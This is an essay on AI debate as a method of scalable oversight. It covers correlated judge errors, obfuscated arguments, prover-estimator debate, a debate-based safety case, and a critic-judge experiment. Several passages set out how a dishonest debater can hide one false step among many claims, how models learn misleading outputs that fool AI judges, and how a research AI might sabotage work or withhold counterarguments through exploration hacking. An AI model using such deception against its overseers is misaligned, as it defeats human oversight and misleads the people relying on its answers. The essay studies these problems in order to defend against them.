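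A jury helps if its members make different mistakes. Suppose one of three judges thinks 91 is prime, another thinks 57 is and the third thinks 51 is. The majority is right about all three numbers, so none of Alice's lies works. If all three judges are wrong about 91, she wins, and she would still win if a hundred more judges shared the error. Voudouris and colleagues likewise predict that majority voting fails when jurors share a bias.

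AI judges share many of their errors. *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small AI judges, gives a formula for the variance of a panel's error. It implies that *K* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ* are worth about

*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among copies of one model on one test. At 0.95, seven copies are worth 7 / 6.7 ≈ 1.04 independent judges. Mixing different families of models did not make their errors independent either.

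Debaters could also learn tricks that work on several judges. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained against one kind of AI judge learned to produce misleading outputs that also scored highly on a widely used benchmark. Those models faced no opponent, so the result does not show that debaters would learn the same thing.

People from different backgrounds may have more varied weaknesses than AI models do, which is a reason to want human juries. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, votes by groups of people were more accurate than single judgments. But the debaters argued for fixed statements and could not look for claims that most jurors would get wrong. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern average cases, but Voudouris and colleagues consider the worst case crucial. How diverse a jury must be, whether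 its members should confer, and how people and AI models should share the work remain open questions.

Another approach is to design the debate around the judge's errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, but nobody knows which. In the debate it proposes, the opponent can tamper with some of the answers on which a claim depends. A claim that survived this would still be supported if a few of those answers were wrong. The assumed error rate is for a whole distribution of questions, so researchers would have to test it on people.

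### What the word limit costs

When Google DeepMind had a model debate a copy of itself, one side won almost every time, although on the restoration reading two equally strong debaters should keep each other in check. A rule restored the balance, and it was needed because of a weakness in the judge.

Habermas accepted deadlines in court, but this limit is more troublesome because it applies to critiques and rebuttals and not to the original solution, which gives the two sides unequal room. It also restricts necessary explanation as much as padding. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues acknowledge that it can keep the critic from explaining a subtle error clearly enough.

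The homeowner's second system might need 300 words to show how the damp patch and the shape of the crack together point to a moving foundation. With a limit of 100 words, it might only be able to assert this, and she would have to take its word for it. If she then sided with the first system, the limit that protected her from long-winded rhetoric would also have kept her from hearing the better argument.

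A limit on length also does not stop other kinds of rhetoric. When the researchers allowed 150 words, the critic used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the game, though the generator's accuracy stayed stable. The researchers could confirm that accuracy was stable because they knew the answers. When nobody can check the answer, a designer might see one side win nearly every debate and be unable to tell whether it deserved to.

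Wells and colleagues suggest two other remedies. Having both sides write their final statements at the same time would stop a critic from changing its position when nobody can reply, but still let it explain an error at length. A large penalty for objections that the generator shows to be spurious would discourage bluffing. But if the same judge decides which objections are spurious, a persuasive generator could get a sound objection penalised.

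## Arguments too complex for anyone to check

Penalising spurious objections works only if someone can tell them from sound ones. On the restoration reading, this task falls to the debaters, since an equal opponent should be able to find the flaw that the judge would miss. In the search through 1,024 numbers, Bob found Alice's false total because he could count primes as well as she could. But in some long arguments, neither debater can find the false step, even when both know there is one.

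### Debates about physics problems

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people argued about physics problems, including ones about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Barnes and Christiano wanted judges who reasoned carefully but knew little physics, so they accepted only people who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

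At first, dishonest debaters got away with evasion and ambiguous wording. The researchers made the debaters state explicit claims and objections, and continue each debate on one of them. To stop AI debaters from later changing what they meant, they proposed saving a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can question the copy, which can't adjust its meaning to fit the later debate because it hasn't seen it.

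These rules did not stop obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater would give a long argument with very few false steps, and neither side knew which steps were false. The honest debater had solved the problem and knew the conclusion was wrong, but could say only that each step had a small chance of being false. Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They gave no figures for how often the tactic won, and thought it was less clearly useful in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater has many other tricks. The later experiments with human judges are little help with this problem, because their debates were a few hundred words about a short story, too short for an argument of a thousand steps.

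### How to hide a false step

Suppose the foundation of the homeowner's wall is moving, and a debater has to argue that it isn't. It picks a fact that neither debater knows and that is about as likely to be true as false, such as whether an old drain under the street is intact. It then makes two claims:

1. The drain is intact.
2. If the drain is intact, the foundation is not moving.

Together these claims imply the false conclusion, so they can't both be true. If the drain is intact, the second claim is false. If the drain is broken, the first is false, and the second counts as true in formal logic because its condition isn't met. So exactly one claim is false, but the opponent can't tell which without digging up the street.

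The debater can defend each claim the same way, by using another unknown fact to split it in two. After ten rounds it has 1,024 claims. Exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Barnes and Christiano give this method in logical symbols. They suggest that in a real debate, a debater would pick claims that sound like an honest speaker's.

### One false step among 1,000

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false, and checking any step takes a day of research or a long calculation. If nobody can tell which step is false, a challenge to a single step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error. Halving the argument doesn't help, because at every split the opponent has to guess which half contains the error. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the judge would have to check 950 different steps, which is almost as much work as checking the whole argument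 without a debate.

Finding one step correct is hardly any evidence that the whole argument is sound. If the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step, finding one correct step raises the probability that it is sound from 50% to about 50.03%. After 100 correct steps, it is still only 52.6%.

The honest opponent of an obfuscated argument can say, "There is an error, but I can't find it," but a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument of the same length. If the judge ignores the complaint, obfuscated arguments win. If she accepts it, every long argument loses, including the sound ones. She could refuse to decide, but that would let the dishonest debater force a draw on a question its opponent could answer.

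Sometimes an honest debater can explain why its opponent's argument is suspicious. Barnes and Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody is known to have factored. A quick test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't reliably identify which without being able to factor the number. It can point out that checking the proof behind the test is much easier than finding a factor, so failing to find an error in the proof is good evidence that there isn't one, while failing to find a factor is only weak evidence that none exists. But in physics, an expert's suspicion may come from having solved hundreds of similar problems, which is hard to turn into an argument for a layperson.

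In all these cases, both debaters know that the conclusion is false. A sincere speaker would not defend it, so the problem comes partly from dropping Habermas's presupposition of sincerity. Having an equally capable opponent does not make up for that here, because neither debater can find the flaw in the argument.

### Writing out the whole argument

One response is to require an argument whose every step can be checked. This is the approach of doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023. In outline, it works as follows:

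1. Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a careful person could judge.
2. Bob goes through it and points to a step that he expects a person to reject.
3. A person judges that step, and the verdict decides the debate.

Bob may have to check every step of a 1,000-step argument, but the human judge only has to check one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using the method for legal contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and nobody can afford to have an expert read every draft used in training. They also used the proof assistant Lean to check their proof for the case where human judgements are noisy.

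The guarantee assumes that the complete argument is short enough to write down and that the debaters can predict what a person would say about each step. Obfuscated arguments violate one or both assumptions. The claim about the drain takes one line to write, but fully justifying it would require a survey of the street.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that an argument can be short in a form that an AI system can check but far too long to write out in a form that people can check. As an invented example, if the AI version takes 1,000 steps and the human version takes the square of that, the human version takes a million steps. Recursive debate was meant to avoid writing out every step by having the debaters explore only one branch of the argument. But recursion also lets a debater hide a false step in a branch that nobody explores.

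### How much the judge has to read

A long argument need not take up much of the judge's time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how many bits of information a judge has to look up to decide a debate correctly. If Alice writes down the result of each of *m* simple steps in a calculation, and Bob names one that doesn't follow, the judge needs at most

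log₂ *m* + 3

bits. Reading which step Bob named takes log₂ *m* bits. The other three are Alice's result for that step and the two inputs it depends on. For about a million steps, this comes to 20 + 3 = 23 bits, and 20 of them only tell the judge where to look.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that doing much better is impossible. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge needs about 20 queries, and letting the judge choose queries at random would save at most a few.

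The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which step is wrong. Whether the count stays this low for realistic debaters is an open question. If Bob cannot find the false step, he cannot tell the judge where to look, so being able to check that step with 23 bits doesn't help her.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the rules of debate so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, defends an answer, while Bob, the estimator, only gives probabilities.

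1. Alice states her answer, and Bob says how likely he thinks each answer is.
2. Alice splits her claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. She gains when his probability is wrong in the direction she named, and gains more the further off it is. She loses if she names the wrong direction. In earlier rounds, she also gains if she correctly predicts how Bob's new estimates will contradict his previous ones.

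For simplicity, suppose Alice splits her false conclusion into all 1,000 steps at once. Bob says that exactly one of them is false and that he has no idea which. His probability for the conclusion is therefore 0, and his probability for each step is 99.9%. Alice can't find the false step either. If she picks a step at random and says that his 99.9% is too low, her average gain once a person has judged that step is

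0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.

Under the old rules, her argument would have survived 999 challenges out of 1,000. Under the new rules, Bob can say that he can't find the error, and that answer can be scored. She gains nothing, because she has to show that his uncertainty is unreasonable.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, for every strategy Alice might use, some Bob with comparable computing power can stop her from profiting, on average, from wrong answers. For *q* subclaims per round, the bound on his effort includes the factor

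2^(3*q*),

which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. Alice can therefore introduce only a few subclaims at a time.

The proof shows that such a Bob exists, but the procedure it uses to construct him needs the correct answers, so nobody can run it. Training would have to produce him some other way. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of the co-authors later found and corrected.

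### Arguments that can survive a few errors

Bob might also be dishonest. Suppose Alice's 1,000 steps are all true, and Bob again says that exactly one is false. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only 0.1 percentage points off on each step, so Alice can gain little by challenging him. An honest Alice can rely on winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims cannot change the conclusion much. If the probability that each subclaim is wrong is at most *ε*, the probability that the conclusion is wrong must be at most *ρε*, where *ρ* is a modest number.

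An argument in which every step must hold is as unstable as possible, with *ρ* equal to the number of steps. Arguments from many pieces of evidence can be much more stable. Suppose a conclusion is true if a majority of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says 66 do, she loses the majority only if she is wrong about at least 17 of them. But if she says only 50 do, she loses it if she is wrong about one.

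| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | Chance that a random challenge finds one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps, all necessary | 1 of 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Majority of 99 papers, 50 in favour | 1 of 50 | 2% |
| Majority of 99 papers, 66 in favour | 17 of 66 | 26% |

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* turns this into a simpler game. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter more. If *ρ* is at most 4 and the debate goes three levels deep, he catches a false conclusion at least once in 4³ = 64 debates on average. About 190 debates give him a 95% chance of catching it. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, checking everything at the third level would mean checking 970,299 subclaims. Unlike the 2025 result, this guarantee holds for every individual question, and each debater does best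 by being honest whatever the other does.

Bob only has to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion; he doesn't need to know which ones are false. Under the restoration reading, an equal opponent has to do more than this. The paper also describes work by Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) that needs no opponent for some calculations, including ones that still give the right answer when a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong.

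Fragile arguments remain a problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that no set of rules can handle them substantially better if the debaters and the judge can only ask for human judgements and cannot inspect how people reach those judgements. Both the 2025 and 2026 games reject unstable arguments even when they are true. For mathematics, where one wrong line can ruin a proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check, and using debate for the rest.

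How much this matters depends on how many true conclusions have a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should distrust any argument that combines many imprecise judgements and fails if one of them is slightly off. Barnes and Christiano expected that many important decisions would have no argument short enough or robust enough to verify. Neither group measured how common stable arguments are. The homeowner's argument would be stable if it relied on nine separate signs of movement, since most of them would have to be wrong for it to fail, but not if it relied on a single calculation that runs from the soil report to the foundation.

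### Concepts the judge doesn't have

A different problem arises when both debaters understand an argument but the judge can't. Irving and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that sophisticated arguments will depend on concepts the judge cannot understand.

Irving and colleagues thought that a judge need not understand an argument when people can apply its concepts mechanically. In their example, two debaters disagree about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow the dispute to one inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints". If both accept that a free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, the judge can conclude that the free functor is unique without knowing what any of the terms mean. Irving and colleagues expected this to make readers uneasy. A debater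 might slip in a statement that looks logical but isn't, and a judge who can check each step might still lose track of a debate with a hundred steps.

Most expert concepts don't work this mechanically. An engineer may recognise subsidence from the crack in the homeowner's wall, having seen hundreds of cracks and learned which walls later moved. A second engineer can confirm or dispute this, but both rely on a sense of pattern that the homeowner lacks. If the first engineer tries to explain the diagnosis without relying on that sense, the explanation may become so long that nobody can tell whether it contains a mistake. Unfamiliar concepts can lead to obfuscated arguments in this way, but they are a problem even when the experts have made no mistake.

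Barnes and Christiano thought that there are many questions on which experts can be justifiably 90% confident but can't justify that confidence in steps a layperson can verify. They distinguished knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning, which debate can check, from knowledge gained by learning patterns from data. For the second kind, they looked to methods for trusting what a model has learned without verifying each case. A stronger opponent would not help the judge check this kind of knowledge, because it would share the expert's concepts and not the judge's.

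Irving and colleagues made a similar point about methods of reasoning. Combining several uncertain pieces of evidence correctly may require probability theory, and a debater who wants to use it must first convince the judge that it is sound. A more advanced system might rely on methods that no person yet understands. They considered it acceptable for a debate to end in an honest admission that the question was too hard, but wrote that "successful lies could be disastrous".

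### What a safety case would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, written by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. It imagines an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

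1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong or dishonest answers in at most a small, known share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps that share from growing much.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The first claim requires evidence that the system isn't deliberately avoiding high-reward strategies, for example by withholding counterarguments to keep people from learning about them. The researchers call this exploration hacking and say they do not yet know how to rule it out. The second claim requires a game that obfuscated arguments cannot win, and they planned to use prover-estimator debate for this. It also requires people to reliably reward correct answers on the questions that reach them. If an argument isn't stable, the game gives no answer, so instability makes debate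 less useful but not less safe.

The fourth claim limits a developer's use of debate to settings where a few bad answers would do little damage. The imagined setting should meet this condition. One copy of the system advises staff but cannot run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection, and staff reset the data centre after about 12 hours. The homeowner's question doesn't meet the condition, because one wrong answer about the wall could lead to someone being injured. The sketch also leaves out questions about values, so it would not cover whether she ought to tell her neighbour about the crack.

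In 2025 the researchers did not think anyone could yet make a strong case along these lines. The October 2026 result strengthens the second claim because it covers individual questions as well as averages, but it makes no progress on exploration hacking or errors in human judgement.

### What an equal opponent can make up for

An equally capable opponent can make up for the judge's lack of time, because if it finds the false step, she only has to check that one. It can also make up for a gap in reasoning ability if it sees the flaw and can break that flaw down into something she can verify, as Bob did with the primes.

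Equality between the debaters is not enough when neither can see the flaw in an argument. An opponent can still test the argument by sampling its steps if the conclusion would survive a few errors. But if the conclusion depends on every step, the debaters have to write out an argument that they can check in full, or the judge has to go without an answer.

An opponent also cannot teach the judge a concept that takes years of experience to learn. If both systems recognise subsidence from the shape of the crack, one may argue correctly that the wall is moving and the other may honestly concede, but the homeowner may still not see how the crack shows this.

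## Whether the judge follows the reasons or defers to the winner

The homeowner has good grounds for believing that her wall is moving when an equally capable opponent concedes it, because the opponent stood to gain from disputing it. But these are grounds for trusting a debater. A judge who only notices who is winning may reach the same verdict as one who understands the reason for it, though only the second is persuaded by the force of the better argument.

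### Goldman's novice and two experts

Goldman's *Experts* (2001) asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. The novice has to choose without the time, money or ability to become an expert herself. Many of the statements she hears are esoteric, meaning she can't tell from her own knowledge whether they are true. Others are exoteric, and she can check them. The homeowner can measure the width of the crack with a ruler, but she has to take a debater's word for what that width implies about the foundation.

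Goldman distinguishes two ways an argument can justify a novice's belief. In direct justification, the novice has good grounds for accepting the premises and for thinking that they support the conclusion. In indirect justification, she infers from the way an expert argues that this expert probably knows more and is therefore probably right. Suppose the first expert offers a rebuttal to everything the second says, while the second never rebuts the first. Even though the novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are any good, Goldman considers this "dialectical superiority" a reasonable, though inconclusive, sign of greater expertise. He puts less weight on quick and smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can sound better informed than they are.

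*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic. It agrees that novices have little hope of settling the issue themselves, since training gives experts a significant edge, but questions whether assessing the experts will reliably give a novice a better justified view.

Goldman, writing about human experts, lists four other kinds of evidence a novice might use: how many other experts agree, what credentials each expert has, whether either has an interest in the answer, and how often each has been right before. If both debaters are copies of one model, they have the same credentials, interests and past record. This supports the restoration reading, because the judge cannot defer to either debater's reputation.

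It also changes what a good performance shows. Two copies have the same expertise, so if one argues better, the likely reason is that its answer was easier to defend. That is a sign of truth only if debaters have a truth advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the side with the wrong answer is the only one to leave an objection unanswered in 40% of debates, and the side with the correct answer is the only one to do so in 10%. When a judge sees exactly one side fail to answer, she can pick the other side and be right

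40 / (40 + 10) = 80%

of the time, without understanding a word of the objection. If training then teaches debaters always to say something in reply, however empty, she loses this clue. A judge who can tell whether a reply meets the objection still has something to go on.

Even the search for one false step among 1,024 numbers gives the judge only part of a direct justification. When Alice has to claim that 91 is prime, the judge can see for herself that Alice's count contains an error. The search has turned an esoteric dispute about a total into an exoteric one about a single number. But the judge has not counted the primes herself, so if she accepts Bob's total of 172, it is because he won the debate.

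Goldman also worked out how much a second expert's agreement should add to the first expert's word. If X asserts a claim *H* and Y agrees, Y's agreement multiplies the odds of *H* by

P(Y agrees | X asserts *H*, and *H* is true) / P(Y agrees | X asserts *H*, and *H* is false).

A guru's devoted follower is as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. The ratio of these two probabilities is therefore 1, and agreement from a thousand such followers adds no evidence that the guru is right. If a second copy of a model looks hard for errors in the first copy's answer, its agreement is better evidence than a follower's, but the ratio is again close to 1 where the two copies share a blind spot.

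### Checking the critic or taking its word

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) comes close to testing Goldman's distinction, although its judges were AI models. The set-up resembled Google DeepMind's generator-and-critic game, but without any training. A proposer wrote a solution, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. Both then wrote two more rounds of argument before a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct.

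The critic was free to agree, so the rules forced no one to be insincere. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. The judges saw the same problems and solutions as the debaters, so the critic could not quote from a document the judges hadn't seen.

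Since most solutions were correct, a judge who accepted everything would have had a respectable accuracy. Elasky and colleagues therefore used a score called macro-F1. For the correct solutions, it takes

2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*),

where *a* is the number of correct solutions the judge accepted, *b* the number of incorrect ones it accepted and *c* the number of correct ones it rejected. It then does the same for the incorrect solutions and averages the two results. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 75%, but its macro-F1 is only (0.86 + 0) / 2 = 0.43.

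| Debaters | Judge | Problems | Gain from adding a critic | Correct verdicts the judge had checked: without critic → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
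| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant. The first fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions, so the gains range from about 7 to 16 points. The last two differences are not significant, though a benefit of up to about 3 to 5 points could have gone undetected.

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution. The judge also checked the critic's claims, for example by tracing the program or working out the rule again. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own after hearing the critic. Elasky and colleagues say that these judges summarised the critic's objection as testimony.

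One programming problem shows how checking an argument can change a judge's verdict. The task is to arrange *n* points in a tree. Each point gets a number that counts itself and all the points below it, and these numbers must add up to a given total. With three points, the smallest possible total is 5, because the top point counts 3 and the two below it count 1 each. The proposer's program accepted totals as low as 3. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples from the problem statement, found that they worked and approved the program. With a critic, it read that the minimum is 2*n* − 1 and derived this for itself. It then tried three points with a total of 3, a case neither debater had run, and rejected the program.

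The judge gpt-oss-20B handled a similar objection badly. The critic correctly pointed out that a program failed on input 0, where it printed 4 instead of 1. The judge wrote out a table in which the program printed 1 because of a special rule for 0, which the program didn't contain, and approved the program with 99% confidence. Because a table like this looks like checking, counting how often judges appear to check can overstate how often they do.

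### Why accuracy can't settle it

In the three successful pairings, judges who heard the critic scored within three points of the critic. They would have scored about the same by copying its opinion and ignoring its reasons, so the gains of 7 to 16 points are not, by themselves, evidence that the judges followed an argument.

Copying the critic's verdict would often have been sensible, too. The paper's counts imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro, as critic, agreed with about 99% of correct solutions and 22% of incorrect ones. By Goldman's formula, its agreement multiplied the odds that a solution was correct by about 4.5. gpt-oss-120B agreed with 96% of correct solutions and 53% of incorrect ones, so its agreement multiplied the odds by only 1.8. A judge who deferred to Gemini would have reached good verdicts without being persuaded by the reasons, as Habermas's standard requires.

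The evidence that judges did more than defer to the winner comes from the transcripts. In one puzzle, a consultant described its solution as four copies of the original pattern, two of them mirrored. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, confirmed row by row that the solution fitted this description, but did not check the description against the puzzle's third example, which contradicted it. In the debate on the same puzzle, the critic objected that the solution contained the original pattern twice, then dropped the objection. The judge took it up again, found that the pattern appeared only once in each of the five examples, and rejected the solution. A judge deferring to the stronger debater would have dropped the point when the critic did.

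In the consultancy on that puzzle, the judge made a mistake that falls between following reasons and deferring. It checked the solution, but against a rule it had taken on trust. Elasky and colleagues found this pattern in at least 89% of the cases where a judge accepted an incorrect puzzle solution. The homeowner could make the same mistake by working through an engineer's calculation without asking whether it was the right one for her kind of soil.

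Claude Opus, an AI model, sorted the transcripts, and nobody compared its labels with a person's. A judge's written reasons may also differ from what decided the verdict. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, gave AI models 200 moral dilemmas and compared each model's reasoning before a decision with the justification it gave afterwards. In every model whose reasoning they could read, the two used different types of argument in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. A decision can have several reasons, so the difference does not prove that the justification was false. The same doubt applies to people's explanations. The judges of the detective stories who cited physical evidence did better, but that evidence may not be what convinced them.

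### Why rebuttals added nothing measurable

Elasky and colleagues also tried a shorter version, in which the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first statement. It worked as well as the full debate, and in the three successful pairings the judge reached the same verdict in both versions on 94% to 99% of problems. More argument from the proposer's side did not make up for the lack of a critic. When the researchers added a second consultant with its own solution in two of the programming pairings, the judge's score did not change significantly in one and fell by 5.6 points in the other.

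This fits poorly with the idea that the judge benefits from watching two equals answer each other. It is also consistent with earlier results, in which debaters trained by self-play gained at most about two points from replying to each other and judges gained nothing from asking questions. The judge seems to benefit from checking one competent objection by someone who didn't write the solution.

A proponent of the restoration reading can still make the smaller claim that the critic's first statement is already a reply, since it responds to a particular solution, and that one good objection can be enough to defeat a claim. But the shorter version removes the proposer's chance to answer, which discourse requires and which matters most when the critic is wrong. Critics here seldom attacked a correct solution, doing so in 1% to 2% of the puzzles and 3% to 11% of the programming problems. When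 they did, an answer didn't always help. One critic misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7 and declared the solution impossible. When the proposer quoted the row again, the critic repeated its mistake.

Rebuttals may help more during training, which this experiment did not include. Critics trained to win learn to object to almost everything, and in Google DeepMind's experiment a rebuttal offset most of the harm from weakening the judge.

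Five pairings are too few to establish when debate helps. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking were both present in three pairings and both absent in two, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The successful pairings also used the most capable models. The benefit also depended on the judge. When Elasky and colleagues gave the first pairing's transcripts to a judge as strong as the debaters, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge could evaluate more solutions without a critic.

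Telling a judge to check for itself is an unreliable remedy. Given such instructions, Qwen3.5-35B sometimes invented errors in correct programs, and in one case overruled a proposer and a critic who had rightly agreed. Removing these and other sceptical instructions raised its score in consultancies by 8.2 points but lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores.

### What a correct verdict can justify to other people

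So far the homeowner has been deciding about her own wall. Suppose instead that the town council holds an AI debate on whether the whole street is subsiding, correctly sides with the system arguing that it is, and orders every household to pay for new foundations. When a resident asks why she has to pay, the council replies that such debates are right 95% of the time. That gives her a good reason to believe the street is subsiding, but it is less clear that it gives the council the right to make her pay.

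The political philosopher Cristina Lafont argued in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that a democracy must not expect its citizens to defer blindly to majorities, experts or randomly chosen panels. She was not writing about AI debate, but her argument applies to it. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, separates three things that "blind" can mean:

- **Informationally blind:** the person who defers knows nothing about the issue.
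- **Reflectively blind:** she has no reason at all for choosing this authority.
- **Politically blind:** she has no reason to expect the authority to decide as she would, given her own interests and values, if she thought the matter through with the relevant information.

Lafont argues against politically blind deference. A resident who trusts the debate because of its record has a reason for her choice, so her deference is not reflectively blind. But it is still politically blind if, for all she knows, the decision does not reflect how she would weigh the cost of new foundations against the risk of a collapse.

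One of Lafont's critics imagined a citizen who supports majority voting because she thinks it is the procedure most likely to reach correct decisions. He argued that she still governs herself, since she and her fellow citizens chose the procedure and supply the votes. Lafont replies that if consent were enough, people who authorised a dictator would live in a democracy as long as they could change their minds later. The same reply would apply to a public that adopted AI debate for its accuracy.

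Lafont also argues that knowing a decision is probably correct does not let people endorse it as their own: "You may blindly obey decisions but you cannot blindly make them your own." Suppose a reliable procedure concludes that the law should allow gene editing of human embryos. This could be right because the technique is harmless, or because its benefits outweigh serious risks. These reasons have different implications for a person's other beliefs, so someone who knows only the verdict cannot tell which of those beliefs to revise.

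This argument fits moral and political questions better than factual ones. A resident who learns from a reliable source that her street is subsiding can act on that fact alone, for example by moving out. But she would still need the reasons to know whether her own house, which is at the far end of the street on different soil, is in danger.

Lafont's other argument starts from coercion. In science, people can leave a question to whoever knows most, because they only want the right answer. In politics, they also force each other to obey, so they owe reasons to everyone a decision binds, including people they think are wrong. Her example is a mother who forbids her son to text while driving. Even if she is certain he is wrong, she has to answer his objections for him to accept the rule freely, and in doing so she may find that he has the better argument. On this view, an accurate verdict is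 not sufficient for legitimacy. It is not necessary either, since Lafont (2020), in *A militant defence of democracy*, accepts that a decision can be wrong and still legitimate.

The philosopher John Danaher raised a related concern about government by algorithm in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He argued that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in and understand the procedures behind them, and that relying on algorithms threatens both, even when the results are good. He doubted that people could resist or accommodate such systems without giving up other things they value in public decision-making.

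AI debate is more transparent than a system that gives only verdicts, because it leaves a record of the arguments for and against. But the record helps only people who can follow it. If the council uses a system that was trained through debate but now only gives answers, the residents have no record to read.

### Expert testimony that people can contest

Modern societies already act on expert testimony that most people can't check. Few residents could test their own drinking water or calculate the load on a bridge, but it would be odd to call every safety standard illegitimate for that reason. Linares (2023), in *Democracia sin atajos*, objects that Lafont's ideal demands too much thinking from ordinary citizens and neglects the benefits of deferring to people who know more.

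In *A militant defence of democracy*, Lafont says that citizens can rely on science they do not understand, provided they share the priorities behind a decision. During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists and economists could describe the choices a country faced, but they had no special authority to decide how much economic damage was worth accepting to save lives. By the same reasoning, the council could use AI debate to find out whether the street is subsiding, but not to decide how much risk the residents should tolerate or how to divide the bill.

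Even on the factual question, residents need a way to object. Someone who distrusts a surveyor's report can ask for the measurements, hire another surveyor or go to court. Lafont considers effective rights to challenge laws in court necessary but not sufficient for self-government. A council that relied on AI debate could likewise publish the evidence and the transcript, explain in writing why it accepted one side, and reopen the debate when a resident raised a point it had not covered.

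Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, describes rules of this kind for AI systems that summarise a public discussion. Participants can challenge any clause that misrepresents them, and people must ratify the final text and can veto it. To prevent flooding, each person gets three challenges per round, plus up to two more if they belong to a small group:

3 + 2(1 − *p*),

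where *p* is the group's share of the discussion. A member of a group with a 10% share would get 4.8, or about five. This is a design that Zaghouani has not yet tested, and it concerns whether a summary represents people fairly. A challenge to an AI debater's claim about soil mechanics would be harder to assess.

Other surveyors can check a surveyor's work, and together they may persuade the resident or the court. If an AI system reasons better than every human expert, perhaps only another AI system can find a flaw in its argument. The resident still has the right to object, but she has to get the objection from an AI system. If she uses a copy of the system she is challenging, its failure to find a flaw adds little reassurance. She would do better with a system from another developer, and with objections that lead to something a person can measure.

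### Proofs that nobody has to follow

A machine-checked proof needs no judge, because a program such as Lean checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to help prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Georges Gonthier completed a machine-checked version in 2005. A person who trusts the checker can be as sure of this theorem as of almost anything without understanding why four colours are enough.

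A person who relies on the checker is certain of the result without understanding it. In Goldman's terms, her justification is indirect, and it rests on the checker's reliability instead of a speaker's performance. Rhetoric cannot corrupt the result because it does not affect the checker. But she has not yielded to the better argument, because she has not followed one.

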